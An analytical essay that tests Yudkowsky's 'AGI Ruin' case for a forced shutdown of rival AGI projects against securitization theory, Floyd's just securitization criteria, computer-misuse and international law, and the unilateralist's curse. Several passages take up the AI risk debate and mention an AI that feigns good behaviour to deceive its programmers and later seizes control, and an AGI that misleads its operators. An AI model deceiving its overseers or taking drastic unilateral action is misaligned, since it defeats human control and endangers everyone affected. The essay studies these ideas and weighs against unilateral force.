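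A different version of the theory might fit better. Léonard and Kaunert report a consensus that the original theory left several parts of the process underdeveloped. Balzacq (2005) argues that studying speech acts is a poor guide to real security practices. That theory attributes power to the right words, used according to the rules, but many real security statements break the rule that the speaker should be sincere. Balzacq instead proposes treating securitization as a strategic practice whose success depends on the circumstances, what the listeners are already disposed to believe, and how much power the speaker and listeners each have.

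This helps to explain why *AGI Ruin* can seem obvious to one reader and absurd to another. Someone who has spent years failing to work out how to align a hypothetical superintelligence will find the deadline frightening, while a legislator who has never thought about alignment may dismiss the argument when it reaches nanomachines. But paying more attention to the audience makes a forced shutdown harder to fit into the theory. The audience matters to Balzacq partly because it has power of its own, and a forced shutdown requires an AI so capable that this power would make no difference.

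Vuori defends the speech-act version by separating what people do in speaking from the effects they have on their listeners. A securitizing move can be complete and correct, and change the situation, without persuading anyone. In his 2011 book, he compares it to throwing a punch, which starts a fight even if it misses. On this account, *AGI Ruin* could be a securitizing move even if every reader outside the AI safety community rejected it, because Yudkowsky would still have told the world that the first group with AGI must stop the others.

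Vuori also says that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for action against a threat. People may accept that something threatens their survival and still do nothing, and a government may act without convincing anyone. Whether *AGI Ruin* is a securitizing move is therefore a separate question from whether a forced shutdown involves securitization. Yudkowsky can make a securitizing move by publishing an argument, even if the act he argues for could take place without securitization.

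Other scholars, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher Michel Foucault, think that people create security issues mainly through what they routinely do. For example, border guards who always search travellers from one country are treating them as a threat, whether or not any minister has made a speech about it. By this standard, a group that destroyed the world's GPUs would make AGI development a security issue by acting as if it were one. The account would fit even better if the group's nanomachines kept melting new chips, because enforcement would then be routine.

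Wæver has resisted this approach. Vuori reports that he worries that if every practice counts, scholars will describe whole social situations without explaining them, and will replace questions about responsibility with questions about causes. Here, an account that concentrated on the nanomachines' routine could easily lose sight of the people who decided to release them. There is also no practice to study, because people have argued about a forced shutdown but nobody has carried one out.

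An audience might still matter afterwards. The group would presumably want to explain why it had melted everyone's computers, and *AGI Ruin* contains most of the explanation. The explanation would then serve to legitimate a past act, as Deng's speech did. People could reject it, and perhaps refuse to obey the group from then on, but they could not undo the shutdown.

*AGI Ruin* is best read as containing a securitizing move that has persuaded a few people. Its referent object, threat, deadline and way out fit the theory closely, and its speaker fits loosely. Its measure fits if we take it to be the unnamed act Yudkowsky thinks necessary, rather than the GPU example. A forced shutdown itself does not fit the 1998 theory, because it would not require the wider audience's acceptance.

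Legislators, voters or allies can normally block an emergency measure by refusing to accept that there is an emergency. Their refusal would do little against a group that already had an AI able to force rival projects to shut down and was willing to use it. To stop a forced shutdown, the refusal would have to come from inside the group, or from outsiders before the AI was ready.

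## If the danger is real, is it right to name other developers an existential threat?

If an astronomer announced that an asteroid was heading for Earth and asked governments to set aside the usual rules to deflect it, she would be making a textbook securitizing move, but she might also be right. A defender of the pivotal-act argument can say that warnings about AGI may likewise be both securitizing and correct.

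The 1998 theory can't settle whether the defender is right, because it doesn't assess whether threats are real. The political scientist Rita Floyd recounts in *The Morality of Security* (2019) that its creators declined to "peek behind" the construction of a threat to see whether it was really there. They expected to learn more from how threats get named, and the choice also reflected their moral convictions about security politics.

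This makes the theory of little use to a sincere believer. Wæver recommends asking people why they call something a security issue and what would follow. In *States, last resort and the obligation to securitize*, Floyd (2019) doubts that asking has much effect, since most people who securitize an issue think the threat is real, and the theory can't be used to show them when they are wrong. If someone asked Yudkowsky why he considers AGI a threat to everyone's survival, he could answer with his numbered list of reasons.

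### Floyd's criteria

Floyd's own just securitization theory borrows from the just war tradition, in which scholars have argued for centuries about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. She summarizes the theory in eleven criteria in *Symposium introduction*. She thinks securitization is sometimes permissible, for instance against a widespread and very deadly infectious disease. But her criteria are strict, and she concedes that perhaps no real case meets them.

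| Stage | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | An objective existential threat: a danger sufficiently likely to destroy something, or its essential character |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs. Human beings qualify in their own right |
| Starting | Right intention | The actor sincerely means to protect what it claims to be protecting |
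| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, counting only the good named in the just cause |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization has better prospects than less harmful options |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and aim only at the threat |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures are effective, aim to do the least harm overall, and hurt the referent object less than giving up would |
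| Conduct | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect a limited number of relevant human rights |
| Ending | Timing | A just securitization ends once the threat and any related new ones are gone; an unjust one ends at once |
| Ending | Action | The actor ideally announces the end in public, and drops the measures and the security language immediately |
| Ending | Long-term aim | The actor makes repairs, so that the emergency does not start again |

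An actor who meets the first five criteria may securitize an issue but doesn't have to. Floyd leaves out legitimate authority because she wants the theory to cover actors other than states. She also doesn't require an audience's consent, so her theory is easier than the 1998 version to apply to a forced shutdown.

In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Floyd distinguishes rhetorical securitization, in which someone describes a threat and an audience accepts the description, from full securitization, in which the speaker or someone under the speaker's power also changes their behavior. A scientist who calls a company an existential threat and asks for inspections needs good evidence, as any accuser does, but doesn't need to show that sabotage would be proportionate. Stricter criteria, including proportionality, apply when the label is used to justify force.

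### Is there an objective threat?

If the first criterion, that the threat be objective, isn't met, meeting the others can't justify securitization. On Floyd's account, a response to a threat that doesn't exist can't be proportionate, however well-meaning the people behind it are. An objective threat needn't be certain, but it must be sufficiently probable, though the criterion gives no figure. Floyd judges whether an act is permissible by the evidence available at the time.

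Yudkowsky's evidence consists mostly of arguments about systems that nobody has built, and he argues that watching weaker systems won't settle the matter. He expects that an AI will behave well in order to deceive its programmers. If this deception is typical in how early it appears, he reasons, about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after the deception does. Others may appear only when the AI has a real opportunity to kill its programmers and take over. If he is right, reassuring tests of today's AI are weak evidence that superintelligence will be safe. But a danger that produces so little evidence beforehand is also very hard to distinguish from no danger, which is awkward under a standard based on available evidence.

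Other researchers support parts of his case. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, expects AI to reach human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive skills if current trends continue. His forecast makes AGI more plausible but doesn't show that it would kill anyone. The hundreds of scientists MIRI cites endorsed treating the risk of extinction as a global priority, but someone could do that and still think extinction unlikely.

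Politicians' statements are weaker evidence of the danger because politicians are mostly repeating what experts have told them. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements by American politicians of both parties. One speaker in the summer of 2025 called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats we face. Another said that some experts expect AGI within a few years while others think it is decades away, if it is possible at all. These statements do show that the claim is getting more attention.

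Some critics reject the premise that the danger is real. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international affairs, puts the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He points out that AI companies and defence contractors profit from dramatic predictions, and he uses "securitization" to mean exaggeration of this kind. That incentive exists, but it doesn't make the predictions false, and it applies less to MIRI, which wants AI companies to stop, than to the companies themselves.

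Lindsay's deeper objection is that computers "don't give a damn" and can't make moral commitments or exercise the judgement on which war and politics depend. He may be right, but this does little to answer Yudkowsky, whose imagined AI kills people for their atoms because it doesn't care about them. Lindsay also defines AGI as a single system that exceeds human abilities in all areas. But an AI that was good enough at hacking or biology could be very dangerous even if it were worse than humans at other things.

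Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at how well academic papers support their warnings about existential risk from AI. They narrowed 233 search results from two databases to 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject. They found many bold claims with little to back them up, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would occur. Some papers made the danger depend on machines becoming conscious, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. The papers rarely discussed who owns the infrastructure or how institutions might respond.

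This is a fair complaint about the papers, but it doesn't refute *AGI Ruin*, whose argument doesn't depend on machines being conscious. The review also left out blogs and books, although Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that such publications dominate the debate. Their most relevant point for Floyd's theory is that we can judge how plausible these futures are but can't prove or disprove them. A defender would answer that even a 10% chance of everyone dying is high enough, and that nobody would board an aeroplane with those odds. A critic would ask where the 10% came from, since engineers can estimate the risk of a crash from past crashes but there is no such record for human extinction.

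The critic has a point about precision, but that doesn't make the probability negligible. The evidence justifies taking the danger seriously and paying for precautions, but it doesn't establish the near-certainty that Yudkowsky's argument assumes and that much of the case for force depends on.

### Evidence against a particular developer

Even if AGI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky says, a particular company developing it may not be an existential threat. In 2005, when terrorism was a real threat in London, police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician on his way to work, because they mistook him for a terrorist. Floyd uses his death to show how security measures can harm people who have nothing to do with the danger.

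Nathalie Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, argues that the theory doesn't account for how complicated it is to evaluate a threat. By Rataj's account, Floyd would examine an adversary's intentions and capabilities, and compare what it says with what it does. An AI company's intentions are easy to evaluate, because hardly any developer wants to kill everyone.

This fits Floyd's category of "agent-caused" threats, which are side effects of what people do. She distinguishes them from threats that someone intends and from threats without a human source, such as an asteroid. People can cause a threat through obliviousness, when they don't realize what they are doing, or through harmful neglect, when they fail to guard against harm they could have foreseen. By this standard, a developer who dismisses AGI safety may be oblivious, while one who warns of extinction and keeps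 building is guilty of neglect. The oblivious developer isn't necessarily less dangerous, but it would be strange to treat that developer as the only culprit.

An accuser would need evidence that the developer could build AGI soon, that its AGI would probably be unaligned, and that the developer would continue regardless. According to the University of Birmingham, when Floyd considered climate change, she wanted to compare what natural scientists say about its likely consequences with what social scientists know about matters such as state failure. A case against an AI company would similarly need a computer science assessment of its methods and some study of how the company behaves under pressure.

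*AGI Ruin* offers very little evidence that Facebook AI Research in particular was an existential threat. The lab leaders' scorn for AGI safety is relevant to whether they would listen to warnings, but it doesn't show how close the lab was to AGI in 2022. It also couldn't justify acting against the lab years later, when its staff and plans might have changed.

Yudkowsky's defenders could say that evidence about each developer is unnecessary. If nobody knows how to align an AGI, every project that gets close to building one is dangerous, just as nobody should keep smallpox at home, however careful they are. This is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, but a worse one for a forced shutdown, because the group carrying it out would exempt itself on the grounds that it had examined its own AGI and found it aligned. If evidence about a particular system can exempt that group, a rival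 should have the chance to offer the same kind of evidence.

### The thing protected and the motives of its protectors

A forced shutdown easily meets Floyd's criterion of a just referent because it would protect human beings, whom she regards as valuable in themselves. States, species and ecosystems deserve protection only if they contribute to human needs. A critic could reasonably object if the group started protecting something other than humanity. Arbital judged pivotal acts by the difference they would make in a billion years. Floyd's theory accepts the survival of people now alive as a just cause, but her list of things that can justify emergency measures does not include a particular vision of the distant future.

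Intention is harder to judge. If the engineers honestly believed they were about to die, they would meet the criterion even if their company also became extremely rich, because Floyd requires sincerity but doesn't say that the actor must gain nothing. But people can also use a real threat as a pretext for other aims. During the COVID-19 pandemic, critics accused some illiberal governments of using emergency measures mainly to strengthen their hold on society.

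It would also help to compare what the group says with what it does. If it melted its rivals' chips, kept its own and went on selling AI products, outsiders would have good reason to doubt its explanation. The explanation would be more convincing if the group also gave up any hardware it didn't need to maintain the shutdown. But this evidence would come only after the act, so engineers deciding whether to take part would have to rely on the company's promises.

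### Weighing the deaths

Floyd borrows the criminologist Lucia Zedner's comparison of security to a fire engine rushing to a fire so fast that it may run people over on the way. Yudkowsky's standard, a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, would permit a great many deaths in the course of averting the danger.

Whether this is proportionate depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose acting has an almost 50% chance of killing exactly a billion people, and otherwise ends the danger completely. The expected death toll of acting is then about 500 million. If rival projects would kill all eight billion people with probability *p*, the expected death toll of waiting is 8*p* billion. Acting has the lower expected death toll if *p* is above about 6%.

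But "more than a billion" could mean everyone. If the bad outcome is extinction, the expected toll of acting is four billion, and *p* has to be above 50%. Yudkowsky thinks *p* is close to 100%, so acting looks clearly better to him in both cases. Someone who puts *p* at 10% would accept the gamble only if the bad outcome killed fewer than 1.6 billion people. Two people can therefore agree about the value of every human life and still disagree about whether the act would save more lives than it took.

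Counting future generations would strengthen the case for acting if the bad outcome left survivors, because they could still have descendants. It wouldn't change the 50% threshold if the bad outcome killed everyone. The group also couldn't strengthen its case by promising that its AGI would cure diseases, because Floyd counts only the good of averting the threat.

Yudkowsky is aiming for a risk lower than 50%. He says anyone who got that far could probably bring it below 5% with only slightly more effort, which would lower the two thresholds to about 0.6% and 5%. That would be a much better trade, but the claim about the extra effort is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist.

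If the group's own AGI had nearly a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, it would also be an existential threat by Floyd's definition, which covers danger to individuals as well as to whole societies. The other developers would then have a just reason to stop the group that was trying to stop them. Yudkowsky's defenders can say that the group's gamble offers a way out of the danger, while its rivals' gamble does not. That moral difference holds only for people who trust the group's estimate of its own risk.

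### Prospects against less harmful options

Floyd's criterion of success is comparative, which helps the defender. The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale worried that it would condemn the armed slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which all failed and never had a reasonable chance. Floyd answered that an act needs better prospects than the less harmful options, even if its own prospects are poor. A forced shutdown with a 5% chance of working could therefore meet the criterion if every peaceful plan had a 1% chance.

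The comparison with the uprisings is limited because rebelling slaves risked their own lives against the people who enslaved them, whereas a failed shutdown could kill billions who had no part in the dispute. That harm counts against a plan under the proportionality criterion, so even the most promising plan available can be wrong.

Critics would also dispute the forecast that peaceful plans would do worse. Yudkowsky expects governments not to understand the danger in time, but he has no record of failed attempts to show them an actual AGI, because nobody has had one. Floyd doesn't require such a record for an act to be permissible, but with rare exceptions she requires one for it to be a duty. Her later chapter *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* explains that actors must normally have tried the feasible, less harmful options at least once and seen them fail. She doesn't ask them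 to try everything, because more talks are always possible.

Point 6 of *AGI Ruin* claims that there is a duty to act. A defender could appeal to Floyd's exception for cases where the evidence is already clear, such as when missiles are flying towards a country and its government has no time for diplomacy. A group with a lead of several months is in a less desperate position and could use some of that time to find out whether anyone would listen.

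The criminologist Ian Loader worries, more practically, that people in an emergency won't stop to work through a list of moral criteria. Floyd replies that they often have some time, and notes that two weeks passed between Boris Johnson first telling people with symptoms to stay at home and Britain's lockdown becoming law. The objection is even weaker for pivotal acts, because people have been arguing about them for years before anyone could carry one out, and an AI company could decide now what evidence it would demand.

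### Restraint during the shutdown

Burning every GPU would fit poorly with Floyd's requirement that measures target only the threat, since hospitals own GPUs too. A defender might argue that a narrower strike would fail because developers could assemble the surviving chips into a new cluster. If so, the broader measure might be necessary, but the group would first have to show that destroying only the largest clusters, or disabling them temporarily, wouldn't work.

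Yudkowsky's principle of minimality favors the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI, while Floyd's principle of necessity favors the effective measure that does the least harm overall. The two agree when the main danger is that the AI will get out of control. They differ when a crude plan is slightly safer to run but wrecks far more property or puts more patients at risk. In that case, Floyd would want the group to weigh both kinds of harm, not just the danger from the AI.

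The last criterion for conduct protects some human rights even in a justified emergency. Machines that melted chips without harming anyone would meet it better than a war would, but the advantage would shrink if they also had to watch everyone who might build a computer, or if the group had to detain researchers who kept working on better algorithms. The defender would say that people have no right to build something that will probably kill everyone. That may be true of AGI, but it doesn't give the group the right to search every house or control what scientists publish.

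### When would the emergency end?

Floyd holds that an actor with a just cause is free not to use emergency measures, but must end a securitization once the threat has gone. With a forced shutdown, it is unclear what would count as the end of the threat, since people would still know how to make GPUs.

A defender could propose a clear condition for ending enforcement, such as researchers having solved alignment and every project having adopted the solution. Critics would point out that the group would probably decide for itself whether the condition had been met, and that it would lose its extraordinary power by saying yes. Even honest members might keep finding reasons to check further before ending enforcement.

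Counterterrorism since 2001 shows how an emergency can become permanent without any single decision to make it so. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras, another respondent to Floyd, describes how, 17 days after the September 2001 attacks, the United Nations Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing. The changes had no end date. The related offices have time-limited mandates, which the Security Council always renews. De Londras doubts that anyone could now reverse the process, while Floyd thinks it would be politically difficult but not impossible.

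A group with an AGI might find it technically easier to stop, since it could switch off its machines, but it might also be more likely to carry on, because it wouldn't need a vote to renew its mandate. Floyd thinks the group should ideally announce publicly that it has stopped, so a group that had kept its role secret would first have to admit what it had done.

She would also expect the group to repair some of the damage, so that resentment didn't start another emergency. Replacing the melted GPUs is the obvious compensation, but if the group did so before every project could build AGI safely, it would give its rivals back the hardware it had just destroyed.

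## Who could authorize stopping other developers by force?

Floyd leaves legitimate authority out of her criteria, so a group could in principle meet them all without seeking permission. If it wanted permission, it could ask its own government, a coalition of states or the United Nations Security Council.

Permission can also mean either moral or formal support. In Paul Roe's *Actor, Audience(s) and Emergency Measures* (2008), moral support comes from a public that accepts the case for action, and formal support comes from a body with the power to authorize it. His example is Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Much of the public opposed the war, but the House of Commons voted for it by 412 to 149, and the invasion went ahead.

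Yudkowsky expects mainstream opinion to reject every pivotal act he knows of, so moral support for a forced shutdown looks unlikely. Whether anyone could give it formal support depends mostly on the law.

### A company acting alone

A company has no general legal power to destroy a competitor's computers, however dangerous it thinks they are. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage someone else's computer, without authorization, by sending code or commands. "Damage" includes any impairment of data, so deleting a rival's trained model would count. The Act also covers many computers outside the United States. It exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence work by government agencies, but has no such exemption for companies. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 allows a life sentence if an unauthorized act causes, or creates a significant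 risk of, loss of life or serious damage to national security.

Using robots to melt chips would fall mainly under ordinary laws against destroying property. Of Critch's four kinds of force, only the media campaign could plausibly be legal from start to finish.

In court, the company would probably plead necessity, meaning that it broke the law to prevent a greater harm, like a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Courts usually require an imminent danger and no reasonable lawful alternative. A developer with a lead of several months, who could have gone to the authorities, would struggle to show either. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognize this defence when no statute provides for it. Even a successful plea would only excuse the company afterwards and would not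 mean that anyone had authorized what it did.

Critch would like tools for disabling hardware to exist, but he doesn't want AGI developers to have them. He accepts what he calls Idea A, that humanity should develop such tools for emergencies, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation is building one unsafely. He suggests devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics without an explosion. He rejects Idea B, that AGI development teams should be the ones planning to build these tools.

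His first reason is that invading other people's property is already dangerous, and using an AGI to plan or carry out the operation would add to the danger. The AGI might be deceiving its operators, or be misaligned in ways they don't understand. He also thinks merely having the plan would do harm, because rivals would race harder and fear for their physical safety.

The plan could also damage the company's own judgement. Critch predicts that the company would have to hire people willing to take a very adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Recruits who questioned the plan might look like potential traitors, and once the team had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before competitors could defend themselves. This is informed guesswork, because he has no real team as an example, but it is a reason to doubt that the people most willing to carry out a forced shutdown would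 be the best judges of whether to do it.

Idea A does not specify who would hold the tools or who would decide whether there was an emergency. When Critch later imagined a worldwide network of pulse emitters, Yudkowsky asked who would control it and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. Those questions are as hard for Critch as for supporters of a forced shutdown.

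### The developer's government

A government has far more power over companies on its own territory than over those abroad. Its legislature can license, restrict or ban the training of large AI models, and its courts and police can enforce the law. A domestic shutdown would be compulsory but need not involve extraordinary measures.

A president or minister who acts without the legislature has weaker legal authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

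In 2026 the US government formally named the AI developer Anthropic a security risk, in a dispute that had nothing to do with extinction. US defence and intelligence agencies have used its Claude models since 2024, but Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on their military use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that he would designate it a supply-chain risk unless it accepted "all lawful uses" by the 27th. He said the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply its models without the limits.

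On 27 February, after Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department's formal determination is dated 3 March.

The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. In August, the California court found the designation under one of them, in Title 10 of the US Code, unlawful. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The court ruled that officials had retaliated against the company for criticizing them, and that they had denied it due process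 before acting, without showing any urgency that would justify doing so.

The other statute was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company has 60 days after receiving notice of an exclusion to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it. Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March. In its brief, Anthropic (2026) told the court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days later.

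The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court ruled for the government. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges agreed that the department had skipped mandatory procedures but considered the error harmless. They also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

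The two courts reached different results partly because the statutes define a risk differently. Title 10 refers to what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the other Act refers to "any person". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court did not require malicious intent, only that the department could reasonably worry about Claude refusing to cooperate mid-operation. One judge dissented because she thought the Act did require malice. Hardly any AGI developers intend harm, so officials who wanted to act against one would need the broader kind of statute.

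Stopping other developers by force would also require much stronger legal authority. Both statutes cover what the government buys, and neither allows it to stop Anthropic from developing AI. The California court ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his authority even by barring contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

Judicial review was slow by the standards of the pivotal-act argument, in which a leader might have only three months. The California ruling came six months after Trump's order, and the appeal was still pending in November. Anthropic had asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026), but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to it.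 Slow review could still help Anthropic because judges could lift a designation, but it could not undo a pivotal act that melted GPUs.

### States acting abroad

A government's power over companies mostly stops at its borders. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any other state. Bombing a foreign data centre would plainly count as force. Most international lawyers would say the same of a cyberattack that physically wrecked the machines, but they disagree about attacks that only delete data.

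Article 2(4) of the UN Charter binds only states, so a developer that sabotaged a foreign rival on its own initiative would be committing crimes without breaching it. A government that directed the attack, even secretly, would be responsible under international law.

The main exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, and the state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Training an AI model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept a narrow right to strike first when an attack is imminent. They often cite the standard that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster set out in 1841, under which the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", and leave no time to deliberate. The risk that a rival might accidentally cause a catastrophe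 in two years would not meet this standard. It is also unclear who the attacker would be, since the developer and everyone in its country would be among the victims.

The closest precedent is probably Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel said it was defending itself against a future bomb, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. A defender of forced shutdowns could say that Osirak threatened one country while AGI threatens everyone, but Article 51 has no separate rule for threats to everyone.

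States can also plead necessity. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "grave and imminent peril". A government that believes *AGI Ruin* might invoke this plea, but the plea can't excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules of international law, including the ban on aggression.

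A coalition would have more power than a single state but not much more legal authority. Its members could shut down their own developers and act in any country that consented, or set up a treaty body to do this for them. If a country refused, Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would still bind each member, and Article 53 requires regional organizations to get the Security Council's authorization before taking enforcement action.

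NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without UN Security Council authorization, to stop the repression of Kosovo's Albanians. An independent commission later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate". In Roe's terms, NATO lacked formal support from the Council but had considerable moral support in its member countries. A coalition that acted against an AGI project might hope for a similar verdict, but it would first have to convince a great many people that the danger was real.

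Some defenders say pivotal acts need not be unilateral, because a government or group of governments could carry one out. One sceptic replied that it was hard to imagine enough agreement for this even within a single US agency, let alone between the United States and Europe. The sceptic thought the act would surprise nearly everyone else with influence over the future, and that the resulting chaos and distrust might increase the risk of extinction even if the act delayed AGI.

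### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only body that could lawfully authorize force against a state that had not attacked anyone. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace. If it finds one, it can impose sanctions under Article 41 or authorize military action under Article 42.

The UN Security Council has a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a threat to international peace and security. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, although no hostile actor was involved. It did not authorize force, but the precedent suggests that it could also declare accidental harm from AGI a threat. An authorization to use force would normally go to member states, as it did in 1990 when the Council allowed them to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A company could take part only on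 behalf of a state.

The United States and China, home to most of the leading AGI developers, could each veto a UN Security Council decision to authorize force against their own companies. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, such a decision needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members, which include both countries, can block it. A country that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, but this rule doesn't apply to decisions about force.

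The UN Security Council could realistically authorize a forced shutdown only against developers in countries without a veto, or if the countries with the biggest AI industries agreed to it. If they agreed, they could shut down their own developers by law, and force would matter mainly for holdouts elsewhere.

### Deciding on the exception

In *Political Theology* (1922), Schmitt claimed that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He thought that no constitution could describe every emergency in advance, so somebody has to decide whether one exists and what to do about it. In *Words, Images, Enemies* (2003), Michael Williams traced the similarities between this view and securitization theory, but argued that securitization theory has a safeguard that Schmitt's view lacks, because listeners can ask a securitizing speaker for reasons.

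Government officials, coalitions and members of the Security Council all have to give reasons to someone. Hegseth's department, for example, had to defend a four-page memo in front of judges. A group with a sufficiently powerful AGI could act without giving reasons to anyone, but that wouldn't give it any right to rule. We can use Schmitt's sentence to recognize who has the final say, but that person can still be badly wrong.

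Legislatures can ban dangerous technologies, and the UN Security Council can respond to dangers that the Charter's drafters never imagined. These powers exist even if, as a defender of a pivotal act might argue, AGI is an emergency that no constitution foresaw and so somebody has to decide. The defender's real objection is that these bodies would decide wrongly or too late. That is a claim about who is more likely to be right, and some mathematics bears on it.

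### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people could each carry out an act alone, the act will happen too often, even if all of them want only what is best for everyone. Each person makes some error in estimating the act's value, and whoever has the most optimistic estimate decides whether it happens. If the act is harmful, and each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one of them does it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

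If six groups could each carry out a harmful forced shutdown, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. This is true even if none of the groups is selfish or reckless.

The table compares this with two other ways to decide. The right-hand column assumes that the act would be good and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it.

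| Who must agree | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six | 47% | Almost 100% |
| At least four of the six | 0.13% | 98% |
| All six | 0.0001% | 53% |

Requiring four of the six votes almost eliminates mistaken acts and blocks very few good ones. Requiring all six blocks nearly half of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and treat it as the same problem in reverse, since the most pessimistic voter now decides. One of their examples is the Security Council veto. If each of the five permanent members independently had a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good proposal, at least one would do so about 41% of the time. The arithmetic therefore supports some kind of vote, but not the veto system used by the Security Council, the only body with clear legal authority to use force.

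Bostrom and colleagues describe a historical case that resembles the pivotal-act argument. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was a sincere expert who changed his mind because he feared a rival's project.

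A group that had to keep its plans secret couldn't hold a vote, but it could still allow for the curse, for example by requiring a higher expected benefit before acting. In one of the paper's models, if only one person could act, they should go ahead when the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1, which is one standard deviation of the error in a single estimate.

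A group could also predict the result of a vote without holding one, and act only if a majority would probably be in favour. One that shared Yudkowsky's view of public opinion would not expect a majority, so it would not act under this rule. The rivals who might have AGI by then would also be unlikely to vote to lose their hardware.

Obeying the law is the simplest way to prevent people from acting alone, provided that it would work if everyone obeyed. Even a group that cares only about consequences therefore has a reason to respect computer-misuse law. The paper notes, however, that where there is no international law, obeying national laws only moves the problem from individuals to countries, since the act will happen in whichever country views it most favourably.

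The curse has critics. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always followed their advice. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting without society's consent tends to be beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones. They also think people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

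I would not expect that record to carry over to forced shutdowns anyway.

Ellsberg published documents that other people could read and debate, and the country could recover if he was wrong. If an AI with a substantial chance of killing a billion people forced other developers to shut down, people would not have the same opportunity to debate the decision or recover from a mistake.

### Would a vote come too late?

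Defenders of pivotal acts reply that this model leaves out the harm caused by waiting. One argued that careful projects are already slower than careless ones, so every extra hurdle leaves them less time to align their systems or tempts them to cut corners. They also compared the demand for restraint to American regulators' obstruction of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from faulty tests but led to far more harm from the virus.

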